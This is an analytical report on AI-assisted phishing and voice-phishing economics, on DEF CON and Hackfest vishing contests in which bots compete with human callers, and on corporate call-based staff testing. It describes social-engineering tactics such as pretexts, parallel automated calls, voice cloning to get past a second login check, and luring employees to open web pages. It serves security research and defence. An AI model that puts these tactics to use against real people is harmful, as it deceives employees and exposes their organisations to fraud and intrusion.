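Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phishing attack brings in $136, an average from industry estimates. If clicks lead to a loss at the median marketing rate of 2.35%, one of the agent's emails earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72. Subtracting the five-cent cost leaves $1.67.

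If each email takes one minute of human work, an attacker sends 60 an hour and makes about $100 before wages. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the profit is $66. At the world average wage of $2.25, it is $98. If only 0.6% of clicks led to a victim losing money, the US attacker would lose $11 an hour, and at 7.9% the profit would be $310.

These hourly figures depend heavily on the assumed minute of manual work. In the 2024 version of the paper, Heiding and colleagues write that full automation removes all manual work, in which case profit per hour of work is meaningless and the $1.67 per email is more useful.

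A bigger problem is that the comparison with human experts combines the click rate from a single email, sent to all 24 recipients, with the labour cost of writing to each person separately. Heiding and colleagues assume the experts spend 30 minutes on each email, which leaves them a profit of only $1.20 an hour at the world average wage. If the 30 minutes are spread over the 24 recipients, the experts' profit rises to about $80 an hour, not far below the agent's $98.

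Heiding and colleagues point out that the shared email would probably fail with a more varied group, so the agent may well have a large advantage there. They estimate that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but the trial gives much less support to that estimate for a group with similar interests.

An attacker also has to build the agent. Heiding and colleagues estimate from their own experience that this takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. At the world average wage and the median marketing rate, the agent would have to email 9,878 people to recover that sum, assuming 54% of them click. With the 10% click rate from the German university, the profit per email falls to 23 cents and the attacker needs about 69,000 recipients. If only 0.6% of those clicks led to a loss for the recipient, the attacker would lose money on every email and never recover the cost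 of building the agent.

### What the voice models earn

Voice phishing looks much less lucrative. In their 2026 voice study, Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller at US wages loses about $27 an hour. Three of the six voice models they tested also lose money, while ElevenLabs, Gemini and Sesame earn roughly $1 to $3 an hour. They again use 260 hours and $16,120 for development, but an automated caller needs different parts from an email agent, so its real development cost could be quite different.

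Heiding and colleagues calculate that the caller would have to run continuously for 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini or 655 with Sesame to recover the $16,120. Dividing that sum by the running time implies an hourly profit of $2.97 for ElevenLabs ($16,120 ÷ 5,424 hours), $2.38 for Gemini and $1.03 for Sesame. These figures match the published range.

The payback times are therefore based on calling around the clock, although few people answer unknown numbers at night. They also appear to be based on one call at a time. The arithmetic alone can't prove this, but the study compares the models' hourly profit with that of a human caller, who can hold only one conversation, and that comparison would make little sense if the software were making several calls at once.

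Software can easily run calls in parallel. If every telephone line earns the same profit, ten lines recover the development cost ten times as fast as one. The table shows the payback time in days.

| Voice model | Profit per hour and line | One line, 24 hours a day | One line, 8 hours a day | Ten lines, 8 hours a day | 100 lines, 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $2.97 | 226 | 678 | 68 | 7 |
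| Gemini | $2.38 | 282 | 846 | 85 | 8 |
| Sesame | $1.03 | 655 | 1,965 | 197 | 20 |

With 100 lines, even the least profitable of the three pays for itself within three weeks, so the long payback times are no real obstacle to a well-organised attacker. But the attacker still has to make the same number of calls. At 109 seconds each, the average for ViKing's malicious calls, 5,424 hours would be enough for about 179,000 calls, whether spread over seven days or 678. An attacker who calls that many people in a week is much more likely to attract telephone companies' attention. Parallel calls also multiply losses, so they don't help the three models that lose money on every line.

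### How quickly the profit disappears

In the voice study, income exceeds costs by a small margin, so a modest error in the success rate can eliminate the profit. If the study used the same US wage as the email trial, the human caller's loss of $27 means that the caller brought in about $7.50 an hour. If the voice models bring in the same amount, ElevenLabs would break even with a success rate 40% lower than assumed, Gemini with one 32% lower, and Sesame with one only 14% lower. A success rate one fifth lower than assumed would double the payback time for ElevenLabs, from 226 days to about 460.

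An error of that size is quite possible, because the survey's 16.5% reflects what people said they would do and includes those who were "unsure". If the profit estimates rely on these answers and only half of these people would actually comply, all three models lose money. The 16.5% figure could also be too low, since a live caller can answer objections.

ViKing's profit would depend heavily on how many of the secrets it obtained could be turned into money. At 109 seconds per call, it could make 33 calls an hour at a cost of about $12.70. With the 33% disclosure rate of the most strongly warned group, it would obtain 11 secrets. If each were worth $136, the profit would be nearly $1,500 an hour. But a password, like a click, may be useless. If 2.35% of the secrets led to a gain of $136, the profit would be about $22 an hour, and at 0.6% ViKing would lose almost $4 an hour. The trial measured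 the disclosure rate, but nobody has measured how often a secret disclosed in a telephone attack leads to a gain, or how large that gain is.

### Costs and gains outside the calculation

The human caller's $27 loss assumes the caller could earn a US wage elsewhere. A human who brings in $7.50 an hour would be more profitable than the best voice model wherever wages are below about $4.50 an hour. Heiding, the study's lead author, writes in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines paid about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects this to change in the coming years. He adds that for email, AI is already cheaper than scammers in lower-income countries.

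The assumed wage also changes the result for email. In the 2024 version of the email paper, Heiding and colleagues used the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and human experts abroad lost $2.00 an hour at the median marketing rate. The 2026 version uses a wage of $2.25, and the same experts make $1.20 an hour.

Automated calls would cost more if telephone companies blocked the numbers they came from. Each of ViKing's numbers costs $1.15 a month, which Figueiredo and colleagues leave out because it comes to less than a cent per call after 115 calls. If each number were blocked after ten calls, it would add 11.5 cents per call, almost a third of the cost of a ViKing call. ViKing's participants were waiting for the phone to ring, but a real attacker would also spend time and money on calls that reach voicemail.

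Attackers also have to turn stolen money into income they can use. If a money launderer kept 30%, revenue would fall as much as if the success rate were 30% lower. On the assumptions above, an attacker would then make about 70 cents an hour with ElevenLabs and almost nothing with Gemini, and would lose money with Sesame. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their email estimates are probably too high because they also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

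The risk of arrest reduces the expected profit of any attack, but it might reduce it less for an automated caller than for a call centre. An automated caller needs no building and no staff who might talk to the police, although its operator leaves records with every company that supplies a telephone number or a synthetic voice.

The model's largest omission understates what an attacker can earn. The $136 figure describes ordinary consumer fraud, but Heiding and colleagues note that a fraudulent company transfer can bring in millions. If one success were worth $10,000, ViKing would cover its running costs with one success in about 26,000 calls. The contractor's call is harder to value because the name of the remote-access software is worth money only if the attacker later gets in and finds something to steal. The model also leaves out spies, who may not want money at all.

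### What has become cheaper

Language models have become much cheaper since the ViKing trial, but this lowers the cost of a call only slightly. Figueiredo and colleagues paid $10 per million input tokens and apparently $30 per million output tokens. Heiding and colleagues' 2025 prices for screening emails with GPT-5 work out at about $1.25 and $10. At those prices, the language model's share of a ViKing call would fall from about 2.5 cents to half a cent. Speech synthesis accounted for 28 of the 34 cents that a call cost, so halving its price would make the whole call about 40% cheaper. Voice models with a thin profit or a small loss are similarly sensitive to the price of speech.

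Lower prices also help defenders. *Game of Phones* (2026), a study of software that poses as a victim to waste scammers' time, estimates that each conversation costs $0.10 to $0.30 at current prices for DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. If such software kept ViKing talking for ten minutes, the attacker would pay about $2.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a language model can screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9, but the defender has to screen genuine emails as well. If 1% of emails are phishing, the share they cite, the defender pays between 34 and 89 cents for every phishing email received, while the attacker pays five cents to send it. Screening can still be worthwhile, because each of the agent's emails would otherwise cost its recipients an average of $1.72 at the median marketing rate.

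An employer that commissions a test only needs the calls to be affordable, not profitable. At ViKing's prices, calling each of 500 employees once would cost about $190 and take 15 hours of talking. Paying someone the average US wage to listen to every call would add about $525, nearly three times the cost of the calls themselves.

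## How live-call contests are run and scored

People were competing for points by making social engineering calls in front of an audience long before software could make such calls. DEF CON has hosted these contests since 2010, and Hackfest, in Quebec, since 2017. Contestants call real employees, unlike the secretaries in the ViKing trial, but the organisers designed the scoring to pick a winner rather than to measure how often employees give information away.

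### From research to the final at Hackfest

Hackfest's October 2025 contest had four phases, according to its published rules (Hackfest, 2025). In the first, which lasted just over three weeks, contestants all researched the same company, looking for the flags on the judges' list. They could use only public sources and had to cite each one for the judges to check. They could not contact the company, except to dial a number to see whether it worked. Each contestant then submitted a report with the flags they had found and some pretexts a caller might use.

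In the second phase, each contestant received a different company and had 11 days to prepare a dossier on it, using the same list of flags. The judges did not score the dossier, but it had to include every number the contestant planned to dial.

Each contestant then sat in a soundproof booth and had 25 minutes to phone the company. The clock stopped for up to five minutes while the contestant was on hold or waiting for an answer, but it kept running while an employee looked something up. Contestants could call as many people as they had time for. If one employee named the antivirus product but not its version, the contestant could ask someone else for the version.

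The four best contestants went on to a final the next day. They had only 30 minutes' notice of which company they would call and which flags to look for, and could ask the audience to help with the research. The final therefore depended more on improvisation.

For 2026, Hackfest merged the first two phases, so contestants wrote their scored report about the company they would later call. It also let everyone continue to the final. Merging the phases saves contestants from researching two companies, but it makes the reports harder to compare, because some companies reveal much more online than others.

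### How the points add up

A flag in the report earns half a point, and a flag obtained on the phone or in the final earns one. The judges add a score for the quality of the report. Each flag counts only once during the calls, so a contestant who gets the name of the remote-access software from three employees earns one point.

The number of points available for report quality can decide the contest, but the published rules do not include it. In the invented example below, the judges mark report quality out of 10.

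| | Contestant A | Contestant B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the report | 16 flags, 8 points | 10 flags, 5 points |
| Report quality | 6 points | 4 points |
| Flags on the phone | 9 points | 13 points |
| Flags in the final | 3 points | 5 points |
| Total | 26 points | 27 points |

Contestant B wins by a point. If the judges had marked quality out of 20 and doubled each report's points, contestant A would have won 32 to 31 with the same calls.

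### The contest at DEF CON

DEF CON's contest is similar, but its teams have one to three members, according to *SEC Vishing Competition*. Wintermeyer reports that eleven teams competed in 2025, each with 22 minutes for its calls. Three judges had already scored the teams' research. Those points counted towards the final result and set the order of the calls, starting with the lowest-scoring team. Going early was a small advantage because the calls took place on a Friday, when employees gradually leave for the weekend. Teams could also earn points for costumes that matched their pretexts.

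Contestants spend far longer on research than on the calls. Chris Kirsch, a judge in 2022, says in CyberWire's *A vishing competition and a Black Badge holder* that most contestants spent 40 to 120 hours on research. About half the flags that year would have helped an attacker get into the company's network, and the other half into its building.

Callers usually ask questions that sound harmless, such as which browser, antivirus software or VPN (a protected connection for remote work) the company uses, what the staff badges look like and whether there are security guards. *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay, 2024) also lists questions about how staff lock up at night and dispose of old keycards. In August 2026, callers also asked whether the company used AI and whom employees should contact about a lost laptop, according to a spectator's account, OneSource's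 *What DEF CON 34’s social engineering challenge revealed about trust*.

Callers earn another flag by getting the target to open a web page during the call. The page belongs to the contest and shows a joke error message, which the caller asks the target to read out so the judges know the page opened. A criminal could use the same request to install malicious software.

DEF CON has given flags different weights. Social-Engineer's *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016), by the company that then ran the contest, lists 30 of them, including these:

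| Flag | Points in the report | Points on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the site has wireless internet | 2 | 4 |
| Whether the company has a VPN | 4 | 8 |
| Which company runs the cafeteria | 4 | 8 |
| Name of the antivirus software | 5 | 10 |
| Type of access badge | 8 | 16 |
| Version of the web browser | 8 | 16 |
| Employee opens the test page | Not available | 26 |

Unlike Hackfest, the 2016 contest let callers score the same flag more than once, so a caller who persuaded three employees to open the page earned 78 points.

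### What callers may not do

Both contests aim to ensure that nobody becomes a victim. The table combines their main prohibitions, with the harm that each helps to prevent.

| Callers may not | Harm |
|---|---|
| Pose as police or government officials | People may feel legally obliged to answer, and the impersonation itself is illegal |
| Make someone fear for their safety or their job | The employee suffers real distress over an invented threat |
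| Call private mobiles or people outside the company | The call intrudes on someone's private life or deceives a bystander |
| Ask for passwords or private details, such as a home address | A leaked answer could lead to a break-in or identity theft |
| Dial numbers that are not on their list | The call may reach someone the organisers would have ruled out |
| Record the calls | The recording may be illegal and could expose the employee to punishment |

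As an exception to the rule on unlisted numbers, Hackfest lets contestants dial a number that an employee gives them during a call. A first violation of Hackfest's rules leads to a warning or disqualification, depending on how serious it is, and a second always leads to disqualification.

The DEF CON contest bans recording because Nevada law requires both parties to a telephone call to consent to it. Social-Engineer says the organisers could not ask the companies for consent without spoiling the contest. The organisers also kept no record of the names of the people called. In DeleteMe's 2025 podcast *Inside DEF CON's Social Engineering Village*, a current organiser also says that recording would be wiretapping.

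However, the ban also means that nobody can check the scores against a transcript later, as the ViKing researchers did. The judges must decide as they listen and may miss a flag or accept a vague answer. Social-Engineer acknowledges that its scoring left some room for subjectivity.

### Student contests in which judges answer the phone

US universities have held such contests without deceiving employees. *Collegiate Social Engineering Capture the Flag Competition* describes the first one, held online in October 2020 with six undergraduate teams. Each team researched a real nearby organisation and named the employees it would target, but could not contact them. Six professional social engineers, who were also the judges, played those employees.

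Each team had 20 minutes for three calls. The judges gave every team similar obstacles, such as putting callers on hold or asking them to repeat a question. They graded confidence, rapport, adaptability and the amount of information obtained. Teams also wrote a phishing email and sent it to the organisers. The university's ethics board decided that the project was not research on human subjects, because the students attacked only the judges.

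The organisers can record the calls because everyone involved knows about the contest. In 2021 they required students to sign a release for the recordings, according to the flyer *CollegiateSECTF 2021*.

Later contests moved further away from collecting flags. *Understanding Behavioral and Psychological Aspects of Employment and Tax Scams* (Park, Bleiman and Rege) describes a June 2024 contest in which 18 teams advised a young job seeker who was falling for a scam. The organisers and staff from government agencies and a non-profit played the job seeker, the friends and the scammer.

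Students in Temple University's contest may now use AI tools to invent characters, draft messages and generate voices. The contest's *FAQs* allow only synthetic voices and forbid students to impersonate real people or organisations. Teams must also give the judges links to their AI sessions. The judges assess how well students explain and adapt their approach, as well as whether it works.

Because the students face similar obstacles, their results are easier to compare than those from DEF CON. But a judge who expects an attack and wants the student to learn from it may respond very differently from a busy receptionist. The scores therefore measure the students' skill but are little help in estimating how often employees would comply.

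### What a high score means

A contestant's rank depends partly on how many points each flag is worth. Suppose one caller gets six easy flags under the 2016 DEF CON list: whether the site has wireless internet (4 points), whether the company blocks websites (4), who delivers its packages (6), whether it outsources IT support (6), how long the employee has worked there (6) and whether there is a cafeteria (8). That caller scores 34. A second caller who gets only the name of the antivirus software and a visit to the test page scores 36 and wins, though the first would win six to two if every flag were worth one point.

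Counting flags rewards callers who get many answers, while weighting them rewards callers who get the answers the organisers consider more valuable. Both results are valid, but readers cannot tell from the total alone which kind of caller won.

Social-Engineer reports that in 2013 contestants earned more than twice as many points from research as from calls, even though each flag was worth only half as much in the research phase. In 2016 they earned 4,352 points from calls and 1,698 from their research reports. A high total in 2013 was therefore mostly evidence of good research, and weaker evidence of persuasive skill than a high total in 2016.

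### Differences between companies

Contestants at DEF CON usually call different companies, so a low score may reflect a weak caller or a well-prepared company. In 2012, the organisers partly addressed this by assigning 20 contestants to ten companies, as Dark Reading's *Retail Fail* describes. A man and a woman called each company, so two callers could be compared on the same target. But one pair per company is too few to separate the callers' skill from luck.

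Scores are also hard to compare between years. Fincher and Hadnagy (2015), in *The DEF CON 23 Social Engineering Capture The Flag Report*, count 150 completed calls to telecommunications companies, which earned 6,772 points, or about 45 per call. A year later, contestants completed 160 calls to information security companies and earned 27 points per call. The total score for the research reports hardly changed (1,696 and 1,698 points).

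Employees of security companies may be more careful. But the contestants had also changed, and Social-Engineer warns that differences between the groups make a statistical comparison inappropriate. The 2016 callers should have had an advantage, because they could all disguise the number they were calling from, whereas in 2015 a coin toss decided who could.

Some employees also know that a contest is coming. One organiser told The Christian Science Monitor that companies had put up posters and sent emails telling staff not to answer questions that weekend. A low score at such a company may reflect a recent warning rather than how its employees normally behave.

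### Luck, and the number of attempts

A caller's result can depend heavily on who answers the phone. In the DeleteMe podcast, a member of a high-school team says one person refused at once, and the next answered all the team's questions without checking who was calling. Wintermeyer estimates that about 30% of calls in 2025 failed quickly, while the rest produced information. If a caller had time for two calls, each with a 70% chance of success, both would succeed 49% of the time and both would fail 9% of the time, so equally skilled callers could get very different results.

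Skill still matters, because contestants choose whom to call. One caller in the podcast picked branches where he expected staff to have time to talk. Choosing targets makes the contest more like a real attack, but it also means the people who answer are not a random sample of employees.

Calling a company many times makes it look more vulnerable than its individual employees are. Hackfest reports that all of its 2019 targets gave away details of their video surveillance. It lists six companies and 321 calls, or about 54 calls per company. If only one employee in twenty would answer such a question, a caller who spoke to 54 different people at one company would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁴) of getting at least one answer. If only half the calls reached someone, the chance would still be 75%.

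The percentages also come from very few companies. In 2018, employees at six of Hackfest's eight target companies (75%) visited a web address that the caller gave them. Even if we treat those eight as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 93%. In IBM's *Scam (increasingly) likely*, an organiser says that every DEF CON team met at least some of its objectives. This shows that a prepared team can usually find someone who will answer some questions, not that most employees comply.

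### What the scores leave out

None of these contests has a control group. Some employees might tell any polite caller which browser they use, even one who gave their real name and said they had no connection with the company. Without such calls for comparison, we can't tell how many flags a contestant got because of the pretext.

The scores also don't reflect what employees do after they make a mistake. Wintermeyer reports that in 2025 an airline employee answered several questions, realised he had said too much, ended the call and raised the alarm. The contestant kept the points, although the employee's warning could have helped the company stop a real attack.

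DEF CON has also let AI callers compete, and the same problems affect any comparison between them and people. A fairer test would randomly divide one company's phone numbers between an AI caller and a human caller, give both the same questions and count the answers from everyone who picked up. Both would have to call at about the same time, before employees could warn one another.

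## AI callers in the DEF CON contests

On 10 August 2024, an automated caller competed against two professional social engineers at DEF CON. Each side had 22 minutes to phone real employees. The organisers created the event for this one experiment and named it the John Henry Competition, after the railway worker in American folklore who beat a steam drill in a race and died of the effort. The humans won by 50 points, although the software collected more flags.

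### The John Henry match

Perry Carpenter and Lisa Flynn built the caller. Carpenter writes about security and works for KnowBe4, a security training company. He had been developing the software for several months, and Flynn, a human systems engineer, worked out the pretexts with him. They faced Stephanie Carruthers, known as Snow, who is IBM's chief people hacker, and her husband JC, who heads a small security consultancy. The couple also run the contest, and McKay reports that they had not competed in the booth for almost 11 years.

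The scores come from Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*. The last two rows follow from them.

| | Automated caller | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 17 | 12 |
| Points | 1,450 | 1,500 |
| Points per flag | 85 | 125 |
| Average time per flag | 78 seconds | 110 seconds |

In the podcast episode *Let's talk Social Engineering* (Carpenter, 2024), Snow says that contestants usually get a list of about 25 objectives. If the match used a list of that length, the bots got about two-thirds of them and the humans about half. The bots picked up flags so quickly that everyone in the room, including the other contestants, assumed the bots had won.

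### How 12 flags beat 17

Carpenter attributes the result to the humans' pretext, which let them ask for valuable flags at the start of the call. The bots asked for less valuable ones first and worked up to the valuable ones.

Starting with small requests is useful because each harmless answer makes the next question seem more natural, but it is risky when time is short. Suppose the caller in the contractor example begins by asking about the web browser and plans to wait ten minutes before asking the employee to open a web page. If the employee leaves for a meeting after five minutes, the caller has only the low-scoring flags and must start again with somebody else.

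Carpenter does not give the value of each flag. If easy flags were worth 50 points and hard ones 150, for example, the bots could have scored their 1,450 points with 11 easy flags and six hard ones (550 + 900), and the humans their 1,500 with three easy flags and nine hard ones (150 + 1,350). If hard flags had been worth 130 points instead, the bots would have won by 1,330 to 1,320 with the same calls.

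Luck could also have decided the contest, since the final margin was smaller than the value of an average flag. The software's lead of five flags is also weak evidence that it was better. If both sides had been equally good and each of the 29 flags had been equally likely to go to either, a gap of at least five would still have occurred about 46% of the time. In practice flags come in clusters, since one talkative employee may supply six, so large gaps are even more likely.

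Carpenter concludes that the humans were ahead only in strategy and pretext, which a builder can write into the software's instructions. That is plausible for the order of the questions but less certain for the pretext, which may have worked because two experienced people could improvise around it. Snow and JC had also run the contest for three years and presumably knew better than anyone which questions earned the most points. Giving the bots the humans' pretext would test whether they could score as well with it.

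### Whether anyone suspected the software

Carpenter writes that none of the people who spoke to the bots hesitated or suspected they were talking to a machine, and that the software therefore passed the Turing test. But the employees had no reason to check whether the caller was a machine, while a questioner in the Turing test knows this is possible and tries to find out.

McKay reports that the organisers do not contact the companies after the contest, to protect whoever picked up the phone. Carpenter could therefore judge whether employees suspected an AI only by how they behaved during the call, which is a poor guide. Most of those who gave ViKing a secret later said that they had suspected an AI early on. Employees called during the DEF CON contest might also have suspected a bot and answered anyway.

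His account of how little the software needed is easier to believe. He built it from commercial services that cost at most $20 a month each, and reports that he did not have to bypass the model's refusals. ViKing also ran on general-purpose services.

Carpenter adds that software never tires and never stumbles from nerves. Snow lends some support to the point about nerves, saying in the podcast that her hands still sweat when she makes such calls professionally, after about a decade. Carpenter also writes that software could engage thousands of people at once, and JC told McKay that scammers would no longer need a call centre's worth of staff. The match gave both sides the same 22 minutes and counted flags, so it did not test the advantage of running many calls at once.

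### The Battle of the Bots

In August 2025 the organisers held a contest for bots only, the day after the main contest. DirectDefense, whose team won, says that five teams took part, including a company that specialises in AI voice phishing and a technology YouTuber with nearly four million subscribers. Each team had a company to call and a list of objectives with point values. The rules banned operators from speaking during calls and banned imitations of real chief executives' voices.

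The judges were Rachel Tobac, head of Social Proof Security, and the previous year's opponents, Carpenter and Snow. They considered technical innovation and creativity as well as the objectives each bot achieved. DirectDefense does not say how many flags its bot captured, so it may have won first place as much for clever engineering as for the information the bot obtained.

The winners, Matt Bangert and Michael Tomlinson, carry out social engineering tests for clients. They gave their system three personalities, each with its own voice and style of conversation, and could switch between them from a control panel. They also used the panel to choose whom to call and to control the background noise. The conversation was automated, but the organisers had chosen the company, and Wintermeyer writes that the bots worked from research prepared in advance.

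Like the ViKing trial, the contest tested the middle of an attack. But the people who answered the contest's calls were at work, had not agreed to take part and were talking about their real employer, whereas the trial's participants were playing a role.

One person called by DirectDefense's bot opened a web address at its request and read back an error code from the page. Wintermeyer, an outside observer, also reports that one bot got somebody to open a web address, very probably in the same call. This is the strongest single result from either bot event, because the bot got someone to act and an outside observer confirms it.

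The one success can't be turned into a compliance rate, because neither account gives the number of people the five bots asked to open a page. If they asked ten, the rate is 10%, and if they asked a hundred, it is 1%. Human callers got someone to open a page at most of the target companies in Hackfest's 2018 contest, though under different rules and probably with many more calls.

### The winners' account and the journalist's

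DirectDefense says the conversations felt "natural and human-like" and that the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, exceeded the team's expectations. Wintermeyer, who was in the audience, heard long pauses, repeated questions and an insult.

Both descriptions can be true, because the team is describing its own bot, which beat the other four, while Wintermeyer is describing the whole field. Long pauses would have been a particular handicap. Snow had said on Carpenter's podcast the year before that human teams that respond fast and build rapport immediately typically do well.

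DirectDefense goes further and says that the contest showed people to be "remarkably vulnerable" to well-made AI voices. A win over four other bots can't establish that without figures for how many people refused, hung up or asked who was calling, and the company gives none. Wintermeyer's opinion is more useful because he had no bot in the contest. Despite the faults he heard, he thought that the method clearly had enormous potential. He also writes that voices with an accent worked best, but with so few teams, the bots with accents could easily have done better for other reasons.

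Nearly everyone who has described these events in detail had something to gain from them. Carpenter's post about the John Henry match also promotes his book and KnowBe4's products. DirectDefense sells the kind of test it won with. IBM, Snow's employer, made a podcast episode about the match, and the episode's page, *John Henry vs. the chatbot*, advertises IBM's security software.

That is a reason to doubt their broad claims more than their scores, since Carpenter reported his own defeat and McKay, a reporter, confirms that the humans narrowly won. But McKay does not give the numbers, so Carpenter is the only source for the counts of 17 and 12 flags, and they cannot be checked because the contest banned recording.

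### Human callers who said they were machines

In 2025, the judges added an experiment to the main contest. They asked the human contestants to imitate a bot and to announce at the start of each call that it was automated. The list of questions stayed the same. Wintermeyer calls the result surprisingly successful. Many of the people called asked no critical questions and cooperated with the supposed machine. Some gave it commands, such as "Please repeat", which suggests that they believed the announcement.

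This separates two things that the bot contests mix together, the caller's abilities and what the target person believes about the caller.

| | Target hears a person's story | Target hears that the call is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Human caller | Ordinary contest calls | The judges' experiment |
| Software | John Henry match and, as far as the accounts describe it, Battle of the Bots | Not tried in these contests |

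A person imitating a bot still understands every answer and can wait while somebody spells out a name, so the experiment doesn't show how well software would handle the same calls. It suggests that many employees will answer questions from a caller that is announced as a machine. However, Wintermeyer gives no counts, and nobody randomly chose which employees heard the announcement, so its effect on their willingness to answer is unknown.

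It may not put people off. Companies use automated surveys and support lines all the time, so a machine with a list of dull questions may seem routine. In the Arizona State University study, 148 people typed in digits in response to recorded messages that made no attempt at conversation. The questions may also matter more than the caller, since someone who doesn't regard an answer as sensitive has little reason to care whether a person or a program is asking. At the 2026 contest, the spectator who wrote OneSource's account heard employees describe their security training to human callers, explain that they were not supposed to give out sensitive information, and then say which communication platform the company used and what happens when a laptop goes missing.

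This seems to weaken the case for a common proposal, requiring automated callers to identify themselves. Such a rule would tell employees what is calling, but the experiment gives no sign that they would stop answering. The table has no results for software that announces itself, which would test this directly.

### August 2026

The Social Engineering Community, which runs the contests, planned another bot contest for DEF CON 34, held in Las Vegas from 6 to 9 August 2026. Its website listed "Battle of the Bots: Vishing Edition" among the events. Four months later, no results appear to be public, and it is not clear whether the contest took place.

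Three accounts by people who attended don't mention the AI callers. OneSource's describes only human callers. CovertSwarm's *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34* (2026) comes from a security company whose team won the "Best Dressed" award in the live vishing event. Schellman's *DEF CON 34 Recap* (2026), by a tester at an auditing and security firm, covers a talk on social engineering and a chance meeting with a client at the contest's venue. These omissions don't show that the organisers cancelled the bots. DEF CON runs many events at once, so an attendee could miss some of them, and Schellman's tester had booked workshops on two of the mornings.

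CovertSwarm mentions one live call that involved AI. A researcher cloned a voice in under thirty seconds and used it to deceive a help desk. The company does not say whether software or the researcher did the talking. It also reports that simple pretexts with urgency and "a human touch" did better than elaborate scripts. CovertSwarm sells testing led by humans, so, unlike a company selling protection against bots, it has a commercial interest in playing down what bots can do.

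The 2025 winners used a chained system, and full-duplex models reached telephone calls only during 2026. The faults that Wintermeyer heard may therefore be less common now, but the contests have no public results from 2026 to show whether they are.

### What a fair match would need

Even if both sides called randomly chosen numbers at the same company, the result would still depend on which humans took part. Snow and JC are among the most experienced callers in the field, and a different pair might have scored 800 points or 2,000. The organisers could easily compare a bot with more human callers by entering it in the main contest as an ordinary team. Its rank among a dozen human teams would be better evidence than a single match, even if the teams still called different companies.

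A test of Carpenter's explanation would also require both sides to use the same pretexts. The organisers could prepare two, one that builds up slowly and one that leads straight to the valuable questions. The software and the humans would each use both, one in each half of their calls. If the software did as well as the humans with the second pretext, Carpenter would be right that strategy made the difference. If it fell behind, the humans' skill in conversation must have mattered too.

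Detecting a difference between human and AI callers would take many more calls. Wintermeyer estimates that about 70% of the human teams' calls in 2025 produced information. If the true figure for software were 50%, researchers would need around 90 answered calls on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it were 60%, they would need about 355. ViKing's malicious calls averaged 109 seconds. At that pace, a caller can fit at most 12 into a 22-minute slot, so even the smaller test would take at least eight slots per side. Contest calls often last longer, and callers lose some of the time to voicemail.

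The scorers should have no stake in the outcome, decide beforehand what each flag is worth, and publish the refusals and unanswered calls as well as the flags. Ideally, the calls would be recorded. A company that takes part willingly may already have recordings, as the airline did in 2025. Wintermeyer reports that the employee who raised the alarm later received the recording of his own call. If nobody can record, several observers could score each call independently as they listen, so that readers could at least see how often they agreed. The contest could accommodate such observers, since McKay writes that two academics sat behind the scenes in 2024 to collect data.

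Finally, somebody would have to ask the employees afterwards when, if ever, they thought they were talking to a machine, and ask the same of those who had spoken to a human. The survey of 4,100 listeners showed that people now often mistake real voices for artificial ones, so without the human calls for comparison, a high rate of suspicion would be little evidence about the software.

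## How companies test their own staff with automated callers

A company that commissions a test can supply much of the information that the DEF CON contests lack, because it knows whom the tester called, may be able to provide recordings and can see what employees did after they hung up. Few companies seem to have tested their staff with calls. Verizon's researchers "struggled to find companies" that run voice simulations, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. That may soon change, because a company no longer has to hire a skilled caller. *KnowBe4 launches vishing simulations for staff training* (Tarre, 2026) describes a feature that lets security teams run their own simulated calls with AI voices and see the results next to those of their phishing tests.

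### From contract to report

Suppose the target company hires a testing firm to make the contractor's call to 200 employees, with software doing the talking. The test might run like this:

| Stage | What the company and the tester do |
|---|---|
| Written permission | An executive with the authority to approve the test signs a document that names the testers and the dates |
| Scope | They agree on office telephones, working hours and one question about remote-access software, with no requests for passwords |
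| Pretext | The company approves the story, in which the contractor is an invented firm |
| List of numbers | The company supplies it and leaves out emergency lines |
| Emergency contact | A manager who knows about the test stays reachable and can have every call stopped |
| Calls | The software makes them, and the tester logs the time and outcome of each |
| Debriefing | Employees learn that the call was a test and how they could have checked the caller's identity |
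| Report and deletion | The company gets rates by department, and the tester deletes names and recordings by an agreed date |

If the caller imitates a real person, that person should agree too. In a late-2023 exercise described by Google Cloud, Mandiant's testers wanted to pose as a member of the client's security team, so they discussed the pretext with the client and got explicit permission to use the voice. Consent was easier to get for the security company Coalfire in 2024, because the chief executive of the software company Albert Invent had asked how his staff would cope with attackers who used his voice.

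The professional tester Rob Shapland describes a complete attack in TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack*. A large business asked him to try to get into a senior leader's email account. Shapland had found a working password in old data breaches, but the account also required a second login check. He phoned the leader using the cloned voice of a senior IT colleague and persuaded him to complete the check.

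Shapland did the talking himself, so the caller was not automated. The test was also a single success against one chosen person, and nobody made the same call in an ordinary voice for comparison. The case is more useful for showing why a contract should state what testers may open once they get in. The leader had worked there for 15 years, so the email and shared files Shapland could now open must have included messages from many people who had nothing to do with the test. Shapland does not mention whether the IT colleague had agreed to the voice cloning.

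Debriefing employees at the end of the call saves them from spending the afternoon worrying about an attack, but they may tell the colleagues who are next on the list. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes a Dutch experiment from 2016 in which the researchers made all their calls on one Monday, explained the experiment at the end of each and asked people to keep it to themselves. None of those called later said they had heard about it.

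### What testers say changes when software calls

A tester who has made over a thousand vishing calls to people now runs the same operations with automated callers, against Fortune 500 companies and government bodies. The summary of the tester's 2026 ONE Conference talk, *Vishing At Scale*, lists three changes: persistence, many calls at once, and texts or emails sent during the call. The tester says this is "not a controlled academic study", and there are no published counts.

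Software can keep trying someone who doesn't answer or who puts it off, whereas a person gets bored or moves on to another client. How long it keeps trying depends on its instructions, and ViKing had instructions to give up early. Simultaneous calls let an attacker reach a whole department before anyone can warn the others. A message that arrives during a call can seem to confirm the caller's story, and the tester uses such messages to push people through password resets and past login checks.

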